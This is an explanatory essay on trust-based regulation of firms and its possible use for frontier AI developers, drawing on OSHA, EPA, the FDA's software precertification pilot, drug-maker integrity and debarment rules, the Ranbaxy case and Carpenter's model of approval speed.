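# Can regulators treat AI developers differently according to how trustworthy they are?

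## What it means to regulate firms by trustworthiness

Regulators have more firms than inspectors, so they rarely watch every company equally closely. In many industries, they decide which firms to watch partly by reputation. Companies with good records get fewer visits or quicker permits, while those with bad records get more visits and higher fines. A trusted-firm scheme is a rule or practice that gives lighter treatment to firms a regulator judges reliable.

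The United States has run one such scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs, since 1982. A worksite can apply to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sends a team of experts to examine the site. OSHA stops routine inspections at sites it approves for as long as they keep their safety systems up to standard.

Governments could in principle regulate AI companies according to how trustworthy they are. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. If one frontier developer tests its models carefully and another does not, a government might let the first release new models with fewer checks. It is harder to say whether the government could do this lawfully and whether it could reliably tell the two developers apart.

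### Size tiers and conduct tiers

Regulators often treat companies differently, usually for reasons unrelated to trust. Many laws use a size tier, a class of firms defined by revenue, spending or computing power, regardless of conduct. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) offer a sample rule for AI that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They argue that a high threshold spares startups and lets officials focus their limited time and technical skill on the few companies that matter most. EU law instead sets its threshold by computing power, at 10^25 training operations, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*.

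A firm's accountants or engineers can determine whether it belongs in a size tier, without anyone having to judge whether it is trustworthy. A developer might try to avoid a spending threshold by spreading its costs over several subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and bank regulators have long had ways to treat such a group as one company.

A conduct tier is a class of firms defined by their record, internal practices or assessed reliability. Two developers that each spend $5 billion a year are in the same size tier, but an official might put them in different conduct tiers. The official would then need evidence about each company and a legal ground for treating similar businesses unequally, and the company treated less favorably would probably dispute both. A spending threshold avoids these problems, so only conduct tiers raise the question of trustworthiness.

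Ball and Ramakrishnan give a reason to care about conduct, even though their trigger doesn't depend on it. They note that a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think AI is closer to banking. A developer might fail to guard a dangerous technical secret, or hire a saboteur, and no test of a finished model would reveal either. They leave open what rules the covered companies should face. A government that accepted their argument could apply the same rules to every large developer or vary them according to how well each one behaves.

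### What regulators grant, and on what evidence

Regulators use judgments of trust in four main ways. The first is a fitness test at entry. Most people who want to handle certain dangerous pathogens or toxins in the United States must register with the government and go through a security risk assessment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) cites this example in its early proposal for licensing AI. The second is faster review for proven firms. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered quicker renewal of water-discharge permits to members of Performance Track, a program for supposedly outstanding facilities (Coglianese and Nash, 2014, *Performance Track's Postmortem*). The third, blanket authorization, goes further by replacing case-by-case approval with one permission for many future transactions or products. The US Commerce Department, for instance, has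 let exporters ship listed goods to vetted foreign companies without a new license each time. The fourth is exclusion of distrusted firms. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its shares.

Anderljung and colleagues observe that a government could license either an AI activity or the company that carries it out. Approval of a model covers only that model, but approval of a company would also cover models it has not built yet, so the regulator would be relying on a prediction of how the company will behave.

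The most familiar evidence for such a forecast is past outcomes, such as accidents, injuries and violations. OSHA compares each trusted site's injury rate with the average for its industry, but the data have been poor. *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013), by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, found that in 38 of the 63 OSHA on-site evaluations checked, the injury rates differed by more than half from figures in the employers' own annual reports. Outcomes are also slow to accumulate, and they are least useful for rare disasters. A developer whose models have never helped anyone make a weapon may be careful, or may just have been lucky so far.

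A regulator can instead inspect how a company works internally, without waiting for harm. It reads the company's procedures, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, recommends in *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014) that inspectors who review a firm's safety system also check how it works in practice, because it may not work as designed. Inspection is harder for AI because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), existing rules give an auditor few substantive standards for judging a developer besides the developer's own policies.

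Whether a developer keeps the promises in those policies is another kind of evidence. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing models and responding when one becomes dangerous. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, so for now a regulator would have little except a company's own promises to judge it against. Researchers have begun to keep track of these commitments, and *Silent Revision* (2026) tries to measure changes to the frameworks that developers did not disclose. Broken promises are good evidence that a company is unreliable, but kept promises are weaker evidence that it is reliable, since a company that promises little can easily keep its word. A regulator who counted only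 breaches would therefore reward companies for promising little.

A regulator can also judge a company by its ownership or allegiance, meaning whose orders it would follow in a conflict. The United States, for example, restricts foreign ownership of broadcasters regardless of how well a particular broadcaster has behaved. This evidence is often easy to get from share registers and contracts. It helps a regulator judge a company's loyalty but is almost no help in judging its competence, because a domestic company with no foreign investors can still run a careless laboratory.

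### The case for trusting some firms more

The practical argument is that inspectors are scarce. The OECD calls it physically impossible for governments to inspect every business, and recommends "earned recognition", under which consistently compliant firms count as lower risk and get fewer visits. Inspectors can then spend the time saved on firms that need watching. The shortage is likely to be worse in AI, where few people can judge a frontier developer's testing and the developers want to hire those same people.

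The other argument is that lighter treatment for good behavior gives companies a reason besides the fear of fines to behave well. John Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, describes the best-known version, a pyramid of responses. The regulator starts at the bottom with cheap, cooperative measures such as persuasion, and moves up to harsher ones when those fail. Firms cooperate at the bottom partly because they know harsher measures can follow. The reward might matter more than usual in AI, because good conduct is hard for outsiders to see. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 argument for independent certification, starts from the complaint that companies that invest heavily in safety cannot reliably distinguish their products from those of companies that merely claim to.

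Air pollution enforcement provides some hard evidence for the incentive. The EPA gets tougher with plants that break the rules, and the worst become "high priority violators", which face more inspections and larger fines. A working paper by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that entered this status in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. The next year it had another small release, similar to one before, and this time the regulator doubled the fine. The refinery left the status in 2013 after making two investments in pollution control. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) valued the whole system by modeling how plants decide when to invest and fitting the model to enforcement records. They estimate that without the escalation, pollution damages would rise by 164% if fines stayed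 constant, and that regulators would have to raise fines by 519% to hold damages constant.

That is a large effect, but it comes from a simulation and concerns getting tougher on firms after they misbehave, so it is weaker evidence for giving firms privileges in advance. Plants in good standing could still expect regular inspections under the EPA system. The EPA also had a lot of data to draw on. The study covers more than 2.3 million observations, each of one plant in one quarter, while Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI.

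### The case against

The first objection is that regulators will misjudge firms. They can give lighter treatment to a firm that does not deserve it (false trust) or withhold it from one that does (false distrust).

Suppose that a regulator oversees 20 firms, of which 16 are reliable and 4 are not, and has a test that sorts 80% of each kind correctly. The numbers are fictional and serve only to show the two errors. On average the results look like this:

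| | Trusted | Distrusted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable firms | 12.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| Unreliable firms | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| All firms | 13.6 | 6.4 | 20 |

Of the 13.6 trusted firms, 0.8 are unreliable, or about 6%, compared with 20% of the whole industry. But half of the 6.4 distrusted firms are reliable. Reliable firms outnumber unreliable ones by four to one, so wrongly distrusting 20% of the reliable firms adds as many firms to this group as correctly distrusting 80% of the unreliable ones. A stricter test would reduce false trust but increase false distrust, and reducing both requires better evidence.

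Averages are also less reassuring when an industry has few firms. If a regulator applies the same test to five firms, one of them unreliable, and each result is independent of the others, it has a one-in-five chance of trusting the unreliable firm and only about a one-in-three chance of sorting all five correctly.

If a regulator wrongly distrusts a developer, the developer loses time and money, and the public waits longer for a useful product. If it wrongly trusts one, the harm might be small, or it might be a catastrophe that no later penalty could repair. The OECD tells governments to ask whether a violation could cause immediate, irreversible harm before doing without inspections. For the most dangerous AI models, the answer may well be yes, which is a reason for regulators to set a strict test and accept that they will often distrust developers wrongly.

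OSHA's program is an example of false trust. The Inspector General found that of 1,834 trusted worksites in fiscal year 2012, 157 had injury rates above their industry's average, and inspectors had cited another 79 for serious, willful or repeated violations. Together these made up 13% of the sites, and most of them stayed in the program. OSHA's policy allowed a site with above-average injury rates to remain for up to six years. The agency replied that injury rates are only one of many factors it considers, and that a site above the average is not necessarily failing its workers. That is a fair point about any single site, but the program is meant for exemplary sites, and we would expect those to have injury rates no higher than average.

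An earlier review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is harder to dismiss. In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), GAO examined 30 trusted sites where people had died between January 2003 and August 2008. It found nothing in the program's files to show that program staff had acted on the deaths, and one of the sites had seven serious violations. The OECD concludes that regulators running schemes of this type should keep visiting trusted firms, though less often and with less burden, because even good performers can slip.

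A second objection is favoritism. A regulator allowed to reward trustworthy firms may also reward friendly ones, without corruption and perhaps without noticing. Coglianese and Nash spent years studying Performance Track, a program the EPA had presented as a club of top environmental performers. They found that its members could not be shown to be top performers. Members stood out most for their readiness to reach out to government and community groups. When the program closed in 2009, five organizations, including 3M, Johnson & Johnson and the US Postal Service, accounted for 142 of its 547 member facilities.

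At worst, the result is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms, usually the established ones, instead of the public. Braithwaite, who favors responsive regulation, thinks money will corrupt it unless a third party takes part alongside the state and business. Secrecy makes the problem worse. ARI (2026) complains that the Trump administration has regularly prevented releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria", and a developer that does not know the criteria cannot easily show that a rival got better treatment. The OECD's later *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* accepts that officials will use discretion whatever the law says. It recommends that legislation openly allow discretion within limits, with public guidelines and a duty to justify enforcement decisions.

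Finally, such schemes can keep new companies out of a market. A new company has no record, so a regulator who relies on past outcomes cannot trust it yet, and its established rivals get faster treatment in the meantime. The OECD suggests giving new businesses a chance to improve before punishing them, unless a violation is especially dangerous or deliberate. This works where early mistakes do little harm, but it is much less useful for a new developer with a very dangerous model, whose first mistake could do serious harm. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that regulation can increase the power of incumbents, and proposed subsidies to help smaller organizations meet the costs of a license. A subsidy could pay for an audit of a young company's practices, but the company would still need years to build a record.

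## The FDA's attempt to certify software makers instead of products

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews medical devices one product at a time. Between 2017 and 2022 it piloted precertification (Pre-Cert), a scheme for medical software under which it would judge companies first and then ask those it trusted for less evidence about each product, or sometimes none. Every product in the pilot still went through ordinary review, and the FDA ended the pilot after deciding that it would need a new law to go further.

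### Why software fitted the old system badly

Congress created the current system for devices in 1976. Class I devices must meet general rules, class II devices may also have to meet rules known as special controls, and class III devices need the FDA's approval before sale. Once a device is on the market, a change that could significantly affect its safety may require a new submission.

This works tolerably well for hardware, which manufacturers modify every few months or years. But software developers modify their products every few weeks or months, according to the FDA's working model for the scheme, *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The FDA also thought that reading the code might not fully show whether a program was safe, partly because software often affects patients indirectly. It wanted to know whether the company would notice a problem after release and fix it quickly. Ball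 and Ramakrishnan make a similar case for looking at AI developers' internal processes as well as their finished models.

The pilot covered only software that does a medical job without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that marks possible disease on a scan for a radiologist to check. The FDA chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants, according to the trade publication Applied Clinical Trials. The nine included Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, Healthcare Dive reported.

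The FDA limited the pilot to nine participants because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. The FDA cites this rule in its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), and lists the small number of participants among the reasons it had so few devices to test.

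### How a company would have earned and used certification

The FDA planned to appraise companies on five "excellence principles": product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. It divided the evidence into twelve areas, such as leadership, risk management and control of outside suppliers. A team would spend two to five days with a company, interview its clinical and technical staff, and trace how its procedures had worked on real products. The FDA stressed that this was not an audit and that its main purpose was not to find violations.

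Each company would have chosen which of its business units to put forward for appraisal, and which procedures and performance indicators best showed its quality. The FDA allowed this because good software companies work in different ways, but the choice would also have let them present themselves favorably. In one of the FDA's examples, a company shows that it learns from experience by measuring how fast it releases changes and whether users like new features. Users may like an update that is unsafe, although the company also tracks critical defects and complaints.

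The FDA would have certified companies at two levels based on their conduct. Both levels required excellence on all five principles, and Level 2 also required a proven record of delivering and maintaining products. Level 1 was open to companies with little or no such record, so a newcomer could have earned some trust through its internal practices alone.

What a company gained would have depended on its level and on the risk of the product. The FDA borrowed an international scale that combines how serious the patient's condition is with how much the medical decision relies on the software. Type IV software, the riskiest, diagnoses or treats critical conditions. Type I includes software that merely informs the care of a non-serious condition. The working model proposed these rules:

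| Product risk | New product | Major change |
|---|---|---|
| Type IV | Streamlined review | Streamlined review |
| Type III | Streamlined review | Level 1: streamlined review; Level 2: no review |
| Type II | Level 1: streamlined review; Level 2: no review | No review |
| Type I | No review | No review |

Minor changes would not have needed review, while even the most trusted company would have had to submit each new high-risk product for review before selling it. A company's record would therefore have made a difference only for the cases in between.

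The streamlined review would have left out documents about a company's general software development practices, since the appraisal would already have covered them. Reviewers would still have examined matters specific to the product, including its clinical evidence, possible hazards, security threats and labeling. The FDA considered doing some of this review by screen sharing or by looking directly at the company's test logs.

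In return, certified companies would have shared data on how their products performed after release. In the FDA's example, a company makes a program that helps radiologists detect disease, and it counts how often the program flags disease and the radiologist disagrees. When these false alarms increase, the company finds a defect in the software and issues an update, and the FDA sees from the next report that the problem is gone. Fixing the problem would count in favor of keeping the certification. Recurring safety problems, a merger or repeated failures in streamlined review could trigger a new appraisal.

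The FDA did not intend to publish individual companies' indicator reports. It had commercial reasons for this, but keeping the reports private would have made it hard for outsiders to check why the FDA trusted one company more than another.

### Why existing law did not fit

The FDA warned in its working model that the scheme might need additional statutory authority. Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith questioned the pilot's legal basis in a letter to the FDA, as Health Data Management reported in *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program*. At least one medical technology group also argued that the FDA should need approval from Congress, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program*.

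The senators objected in particular to the FDA's use of the De Novo pathway, a route to market for new types of device with low to moderate risk. Without it, such a device would automatically fall into class III, whatever its risk. The FDA explained its plan in a companion paper on the legal framework, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019). It would appraise a company and keep the results on file, and the company would then leave that information out of its De Novo request. The FDA reasoned that it would still receive everything the law required, but at different times.

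If the FDA granted the request, it would create a new category of device and, if the device was class II, write special controls for it. Later products of the same type could then reach the market by a different route, 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Appraised companies could file a shorter 510(k) application, while others would file the usual one.

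The plan ran into trouble because it depended on treating companies differently, while special controls apply to a type of device, whoever makes it. The FDA had hoped to include parts of the appraisal in these controls for companies that chose certification. In its final report, the FDA concluded that controls written for the pilot would also bind other companies with equivalent devices, including those that had never joined.

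De Novo also made the test very small, because a participating company could join the formal test only if it had a suitable new type of product, and few did. The FDA could not make participants hand over information that the law did not already require, although they volunteered a good deal.

The FDA finally called its approach "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". It accepted that a full program would require Congress to change the law, but it did not say that the pilot was unlawful or concede that De Novo had been the wrong legal basis.

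### What the appraisals could and could not measure

Even if the law had changed, the FDA would still have needed to find out whether the appraisals worked. It first tested them on applications it had already reviewed. It gave reviewers a summary of a mock appraisal and a shorter package that left out some of the usual software documents. Reviewers generally said they could reach a decision this way, according to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program 2019 Mid-Year Update* (2019). In his slides for a meeting of regulators, *U.S. FDA Update* (2019), Jeff Shuren, the head of the FDA's device center, called for more appraisals before anyone drew firm conclusions.

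The results became more mixed as testing continued. In *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020), the FDA reported that reviewers differed on which of the missing documents they needed to reach a result comparable to an ordinary review. Companies tracked plenty of data on reliability and user experience, but measures of health benefit were harder to identify. More encouragingly, companies could submit much of the evidence remotely instead of through a visit lasting several days.

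Reviewers also struggled to use someone else's judgment. The FDA found that they could work with either a bare statement that a company was precertified, which they would accept without question, or a detailed report that they could examine themselves. Summaries of intermediate length left reviewers with more questions than answers, especially those who had not seen an appraisal firsthand. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, points out in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* (2022) that writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the documents it was supposed to replace.

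Comparing companies was even harder. The FDA gathered more than 250 indicators from participants, public comments, a workshop and published research. It grouped them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and software releases, but many indicators overlapped, and companies used different names and formulas for similar things. One common indicator was defect density, the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code. A company that looks harder for defects will usually find more of them, so a regulator who ranked companies by this number could reward the less careful one.

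Some of the difficulty came from how the FDA ran the pilot. It did not want to fix the design too early, so the first appraisals had no criteria set in advance, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. The FDA concluded that a permanent program would need defined criteria, standardized data and specially trained appraisal teams. The program would also have to allow for different ways of developing software, which would make standardizing harder.

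The FDA did learn that indicators of how well procedures worked over time were more informative than the written procedures alone. It also noticed that some companies could show that they followed their procedures, while more advanced ones could point to times when their own data had led them to change a product. Such changes seem a better sign of a safety culture than a thick manual, and an outsider can check them.

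None of this shows that companies with better appraisals make safer products. The FDA assumed that rigorous development leads to safe software, which is plausible, but its final report describes no comparison of appraisal results with products' later safety. The mock reviews could show only whether reviewers would reach the same decision with less paperwork. The pilot also had few participants, all of them volunteers, so it could not estimate how often appraisers would trust a careless company.

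The FDA became less confident in appraisals after 2019. The working model would have let Level 2 companies sell some moderate-risk software without review. By 2022 the FDA had found that an appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not yet ready to say which devices, even among low-risk ones, could rely on an appraisal alone. Lenz says this may confirm that class II devices still need review before sale, however good the company is. A company with excellent habits can still make a program that misses a disease, and the FDA would find that out only by examining the program.

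### Disagreement over the pilot's value

The FDA presents the pilot as a useful first step. It says it learned about modern software practices, such as automated testing and continuous monitoring, that the old system does not fully use. It still favors appraising companies to shorten product reviews, so that reviewers can concentrate on clinical data and security. This scheme is much more modest than the one the FDA set out to test, but the evidence supports it better. Some information about how a company works applies to all its products, so the FDA has little reason to collect it again for each one.

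Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who advises device companies, told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that the FDA had wasted time and resources on a program it should have known it lacked the authority to run. He also blamed the industry for encouraging it. Thompson had earlier described the scheme as a trade in which companies would get faster approvals and the FDA would get more power, according to Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*. After the final report, he worried that the FDA would ask Congress for too much discretion.

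Critics also doubted the scheme would be fair to new companies. One asked whether it would give certain firms an unfair advantage, according to Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* (2019). Al-Faruque notes that established companies have more data to support an appraisal. Level 1 would have reduced this problem but not removed it, because newcomers would still have faced reviews that Level 2 companies could skip. The pilot never got far enough to show how large the disadvantage would be.

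Thompson agreed that medical software needed something like precertification, but in the meantime he preferred an approach the FDA had set out in 2019 for software that uses AI. A company describes in advance how its algorithm may change and how it will test each change, and the FDA reviews that plan along with the product. The company can then make the agreed changes without returning for approval. Thompson said the FDA had already authorized several products this way under existing law. This approach handles the frequent updates that had prompted the pilot, and the FDA does not have to rank companies by trustworthiness, though it must still trust each company to follow its plan.

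Precertification still has some supporters. Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the FDA, argues in *Digital Health Precertification* for reviving the pilot with more support from Congress. As of July 2026, the FDA still listed the pilot as completed on its *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page and said a new approach would require legislation.

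## How a drug maker's record changes its treatment by the FDA

Under drug law, as under the device law that caused the precertification pilot to fail, the FDA evaluates products. Even a company with a spotless record must prove that each new drug is safe and effective, and a bad record usually doesn't stop a company from applying. But the company itself supplies most of the evidence, so the FDA also has to consider the company. Its record can affect whether the FDA will review its data, whether it may apply at all, and how soon inspectors visit its factories.

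### Suspending review of suspect data

Around 1990 the FDA discovered that some generic drug makers had given its employees illegal gratuities and submitted false data. Every company that had paid gratuities had also submitted fraudulent applications, and when investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one application, they usually found more in the company's others. The FDA concluded that it had to check more than the applications it already knew were bad. In September 1991 it published *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy*, now usually called the Application Integrity Policy.

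The FDA can invoke the policy when a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about whether a company's data are reliable. The agency's staff procedures, also titled *Application Integrity Policy*, define a pattern as more than one instance, while a practice can be a single act. Wrongful conduct includes bribes, false statements, and repeated errors caused by incompetence or negligence. The FDA does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive it. This is sensible because carelessly produced data can mislead a reviewer as badly as invented data.

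Once the FDA invokes the policy, its reviewers stop scientific work on the affected applications until the agency has checked the data. The suspension can cover one application, several, or everything from a particular factory. If only one application is in doubt, the FDA normally handles it through ordinary review, unless the problem affects the whole company, for instance because its staff are badly trained or untrustworthy. A model letter in the FDA's *AIP Procedures* extends the suspension to applications the company files later, except where continuing the review is clearly in the interest of public health.

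To get off the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, a company has to cooperate with investigators, commission an independent audit, and write a plan that explains what went wrong and how it will keep its data honest. The FDA then verifies that the company has carried out the plan. According to the list's revision history, Diagnostic Products Corporation was on it for 18 months, Applied Biotech for just over five years and Hill Dermaceuticals for just over ten. In August 2026 the list still had eleven firms on it, five of which the FDA believed had gone out of business.

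Before the policy took effect, one commenter objected that suspending review of all a company's applications amounted to debarment, meaning a ban on applying. The FDA admitted that no statute expressly authorized it to debar companies, and Congress had recently failed to pass a bill that would have done so. The FDA replied that a suspension may delay a decision but does not rule out approval. It also said that the policy was a directive to its own managers and bound nobody, so it did not need to be a formal regulation, and that a company was not entitled to a hearing before the FDA checked its data. A final refusal would still go through the usual statutory procedures.

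A company that has waited ten years might see little difference between a delay and a ban. Still, the FDA had a stronger legal basis here than in the precertification pilot. It already had a duty to base approvals on reliable data, and a company's past dishonesty is evidence about whether its data are reliable. The FDA could therefore consider the company's record without claiming a general power to reward good companies and punish bad ones.

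### Debarment after a conviction

Congress supplied the missing power a year later. In the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, it declared substantial evidence of significant corruption in the approval of generic drugs. The resulting section of the US Code, *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*, requires the government to debar any company convicted of a federal felony connected with developing a generic drug or getting it approved. A debarred company may not submit generic applications or help others submit them. The law has similar rules for individuals. For some other misconduct, the FDA can choose whether to debar. The Minority Staff of the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations explained in a report to Congress that this depends on whether the misconduct involved a generic application.

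A conviction is a much clearer trigger than a "significant question" about data, and it comes with the protections of a criminal trial. But prosecutors seldom convict companies, and the FDA appears never to have debarred one. Its list of current debarments included individuals but no firms as of February 2026, and its list of expired or terminated debarments included no firms as of April 2024.

A debarred person can sometimes return to the drug industry early by helping prosecutors. Pink Sheet's *Former Generic Industry Exec Who Went Undercover For DOJ No Longer Debarred* describes an executive from the generic drug scandal who had been debarred since 1993. The FDA's chief scientist ended the ban because the executive had given "substantial assistance" in investigations of others, although the agency's Office of Regulatory Affairs wanted to keep it in place. His cooperation helped the government,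 but it did not obviously make him a more reliable drug executive.

### Choosing which factories to inspect

The third use of a company's record, much milder than the others, is in deciding which drug factories to inspect. The FDA cannot inspect every factory often, so it ranks them by risk. It has done so since fiscal year 2005, according to The FDA Group's *A Guide to FDA's 'Risk-Based' Site Selection Model for CGMP Surveillance Inspections*, and in 2012 Congress wrote the approach into law, replacing a fixed two-year cycle. The first factor the statute lists is the factory's compliance history, according to FDA slides on the model.

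The FDA combines this history with other information into a risk score for each site. FDA Law Blog's *CDER Publishes MAPP on Prioritizing CGMP Surveillance Inspections* lists the other inputs, including the type of site, the time since its last inspection, the number of patients exposed to its products, recalls and other warning signs, and the dangers of the products themselves. A well-run factory that makes a risky drug for many patients could therefore get a higher risk score than a sloppier one that makes something harmless. There is no formal process for lowering a high score, and none is needed, because the score changes as the facts change. If the score rises with the time since the last inspection, even a site with a good record will eventually be inspected again.

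In 2023 the FDA began considering the compliance history of other establishments in the same country or region when scheduling inspections, according to Lachman Consultants' *MaPP for Site Surveillance Inspection Procedure Gets a Facelift* (2023). This may well improve its predictions, especially for factories it has never visited, but a careful manufacturer can be inspected earlier because its neighbors were careless. That is easier to defend for inspections than for approvals, because a wrongly chosen factory loses a few days of its staff's time and gets a chance to show that it is well run.

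### The Ranbaxy case

The FDA used most of these powers against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. The problems were mainly at two factories in India, at Paonta Sahib and Dewas. FDA inspectors cited Paonta Sahib for poor records and inadequate stability testing, which checks whether a drug keeps its quality over time, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*. The company later admitted making false statements to the FDA about such tests in 2006 and 2007.

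GaBI Online's *Ranbaxy pays US$500 million to resolve US litigation* (2013) reports that by 2008 Ranbaxy had not corrected manufacturing violations at the two factories to the FDA's satisfaction, and that the US government was investigating the company. On February 24, 2009, the FDA invoked the integrity policy against the Paonta Sahib site. Only that site is on the list, so the policy did not shut the whole company out of the approval system.

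The court cases took longer, with Ranbaxy accepting a consent decree, a settlement enforced by a court, in 2012, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). On May 13, 2013, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for violating drug law and four for making false statements to the FDA, Business Standard reported. Ranbaxy paid $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive and whistleblower, received about $48.6 million of the civil settlement. The court unsealed his lawsuit on the day of the plea, according to Eban's *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (2013).

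The integrity policy let the FDA act more than four years before the guilty plea, but still two or three years after the false statements. In the meantime, the agency's reviewers were working with a company that was lying to them. Ranbaxy said in 2013 that the conduct was several years old and that its current management had cooperated fully, but Paonta Sahib was still on the integrity list in August 2026, more than 17 years after the letter.

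Ranbaxy is not on the FDA's debarment lists, despite its seven felonies. This may be because the statute requires debarment only for felonies connected with developing a generic drug or getting it approved, and Ranbaxy's plea concerned how it made and tested drugs and what it reported about them. If so, a company can admit to selling adulterated drugs and lying to its regulator without triggering debarment, the law's most severe penalty for companies.

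### Why a neutral regulator might favor familiar firms

In the examples so far, the FDA has used a company's record openly, under written rules. A record might also affect how the FDA treats a company without any such rule. Several studies have found that larger and more experienced companies get their drugs approved faster. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter showed in *Protection without Capture* (2004) that a regulator with no favorites could produce the same pattern, so faster approvals alone don't prove that these companies have captured the agency.

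In his model, the FDA does not know how dangerous a new drug is and learns by watching the results of trials. The harm it has observed by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. Before the review starts, the FDA expects a danger of m, with variance s. If it has seen harm x by time t, then

estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

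remaining uncertainty S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

The estimate is a weighted average of what the FDA expected and what it has seen. As the review goes on, the evidence gets more weight and the uncertainty shrinks.

The FDA gets a political benefit A from approving a drug, mostly because patients want it. If the agency knew the drug's danger μ exactly, it would approve whenever μ was below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. But it can't undo an approval without damaging its reputation, because even a quick recall shows the public that it made a mistake. So while it is uncertain about μ, it has a reason to wait for more data, and it approves only when its estimate of μ falls to a barrier below δA. Greater uncertainty lowers the barrier and lengthens the wait.

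Carpenter then assumes that some companies are more careful than others. He adds a company effect to each drug's danger, and the FDA learns about that effect from the company's earlier products. The variance of the effect is 1 for a newcomer and 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, for a company with nine approved drugs and none pending. If the variance specific to each drug is also 1, the total variance starts at 2 for the newcomer's drug and 1.1 for the experienced company's. The FDA therefore needs less new information about the experienced company's drug and, on average, approves that drug sooner, even if the two companies are equally careful.

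More surprisingly, a company with a slightly below-average safety record can still benefit from being well known to the FDA. Its record raises the estimated danger of a new drug, which slows approval, but familiarity with the company reduces uncertainty, which speeds approval and can outweigh the delay. A regulator that acts this way rewards companies for being predictable, which is different from being trustworthy.

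Carpenter also predicts an advantage for the first drugs to treat a disease. Patients with no treatment press the FDA hard to approve one. Once they have one, they press less, so the FDA gains less from approving the next drug and takes longer to approve it, even if it is better. Large companies benefit if they tend to reach new markets first.

These advantages can arise without regulatory capture. In the basic model, the payoff A depends on the disease and its patients, not on who makes the drug. Larger companies get faster approvals simply because they submit more drugs. They also suffer less from delay, since a wait that an established company can absorb might ruin a startup. Carpenter argues that we cannot infer capture just from seeing large companies do better, though he does not rule it out and notes that it could add to these advantages.

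### What the approval records show

Olson (1997), in *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval*, studied how long the FDA took to review new drugs it approved between 1990 and 1992. After controlling for differences between the drugs, she found that the FDA was faster with companies that spent more of their resources on research and were less diversified. She argued that reviewers treat such traits as signals of a company's reputation or the quality of its application.

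*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tests the familiarity theory more directly. It models how the time to approval varied with a company's sales, earlier submissions, lobbying and other traits, using 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including ones the FDA had not approved. The drugs that won approval took about 25 months on average. Having about six more earlier submissions (one standard deviation) was associated with approval roughly three months sooner. The difference in experience between the least and most experienced companies in the sample was associated with an expected time 15 to 18 months shorter.

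They estimate that familiarity explains 30% to 55% of large companies' advantage. They found little support for regulatory capture as an explanation. Lobbying had no consistent effect once they accounted for earlier submissions, foreign companies got approvals about two months faster than American ones, and older companies did worse than younger ones.

Another explanation for the same numbers is that companies with more practice write better applications. Carpenter and his colleagues think this less likely because older companies fared worse despite having had more time to learn about the FDA, but they concede that this is not conclusive. They also had no data on drugs that companies abandoned before applying, and regulatory capture could occur at that stage.

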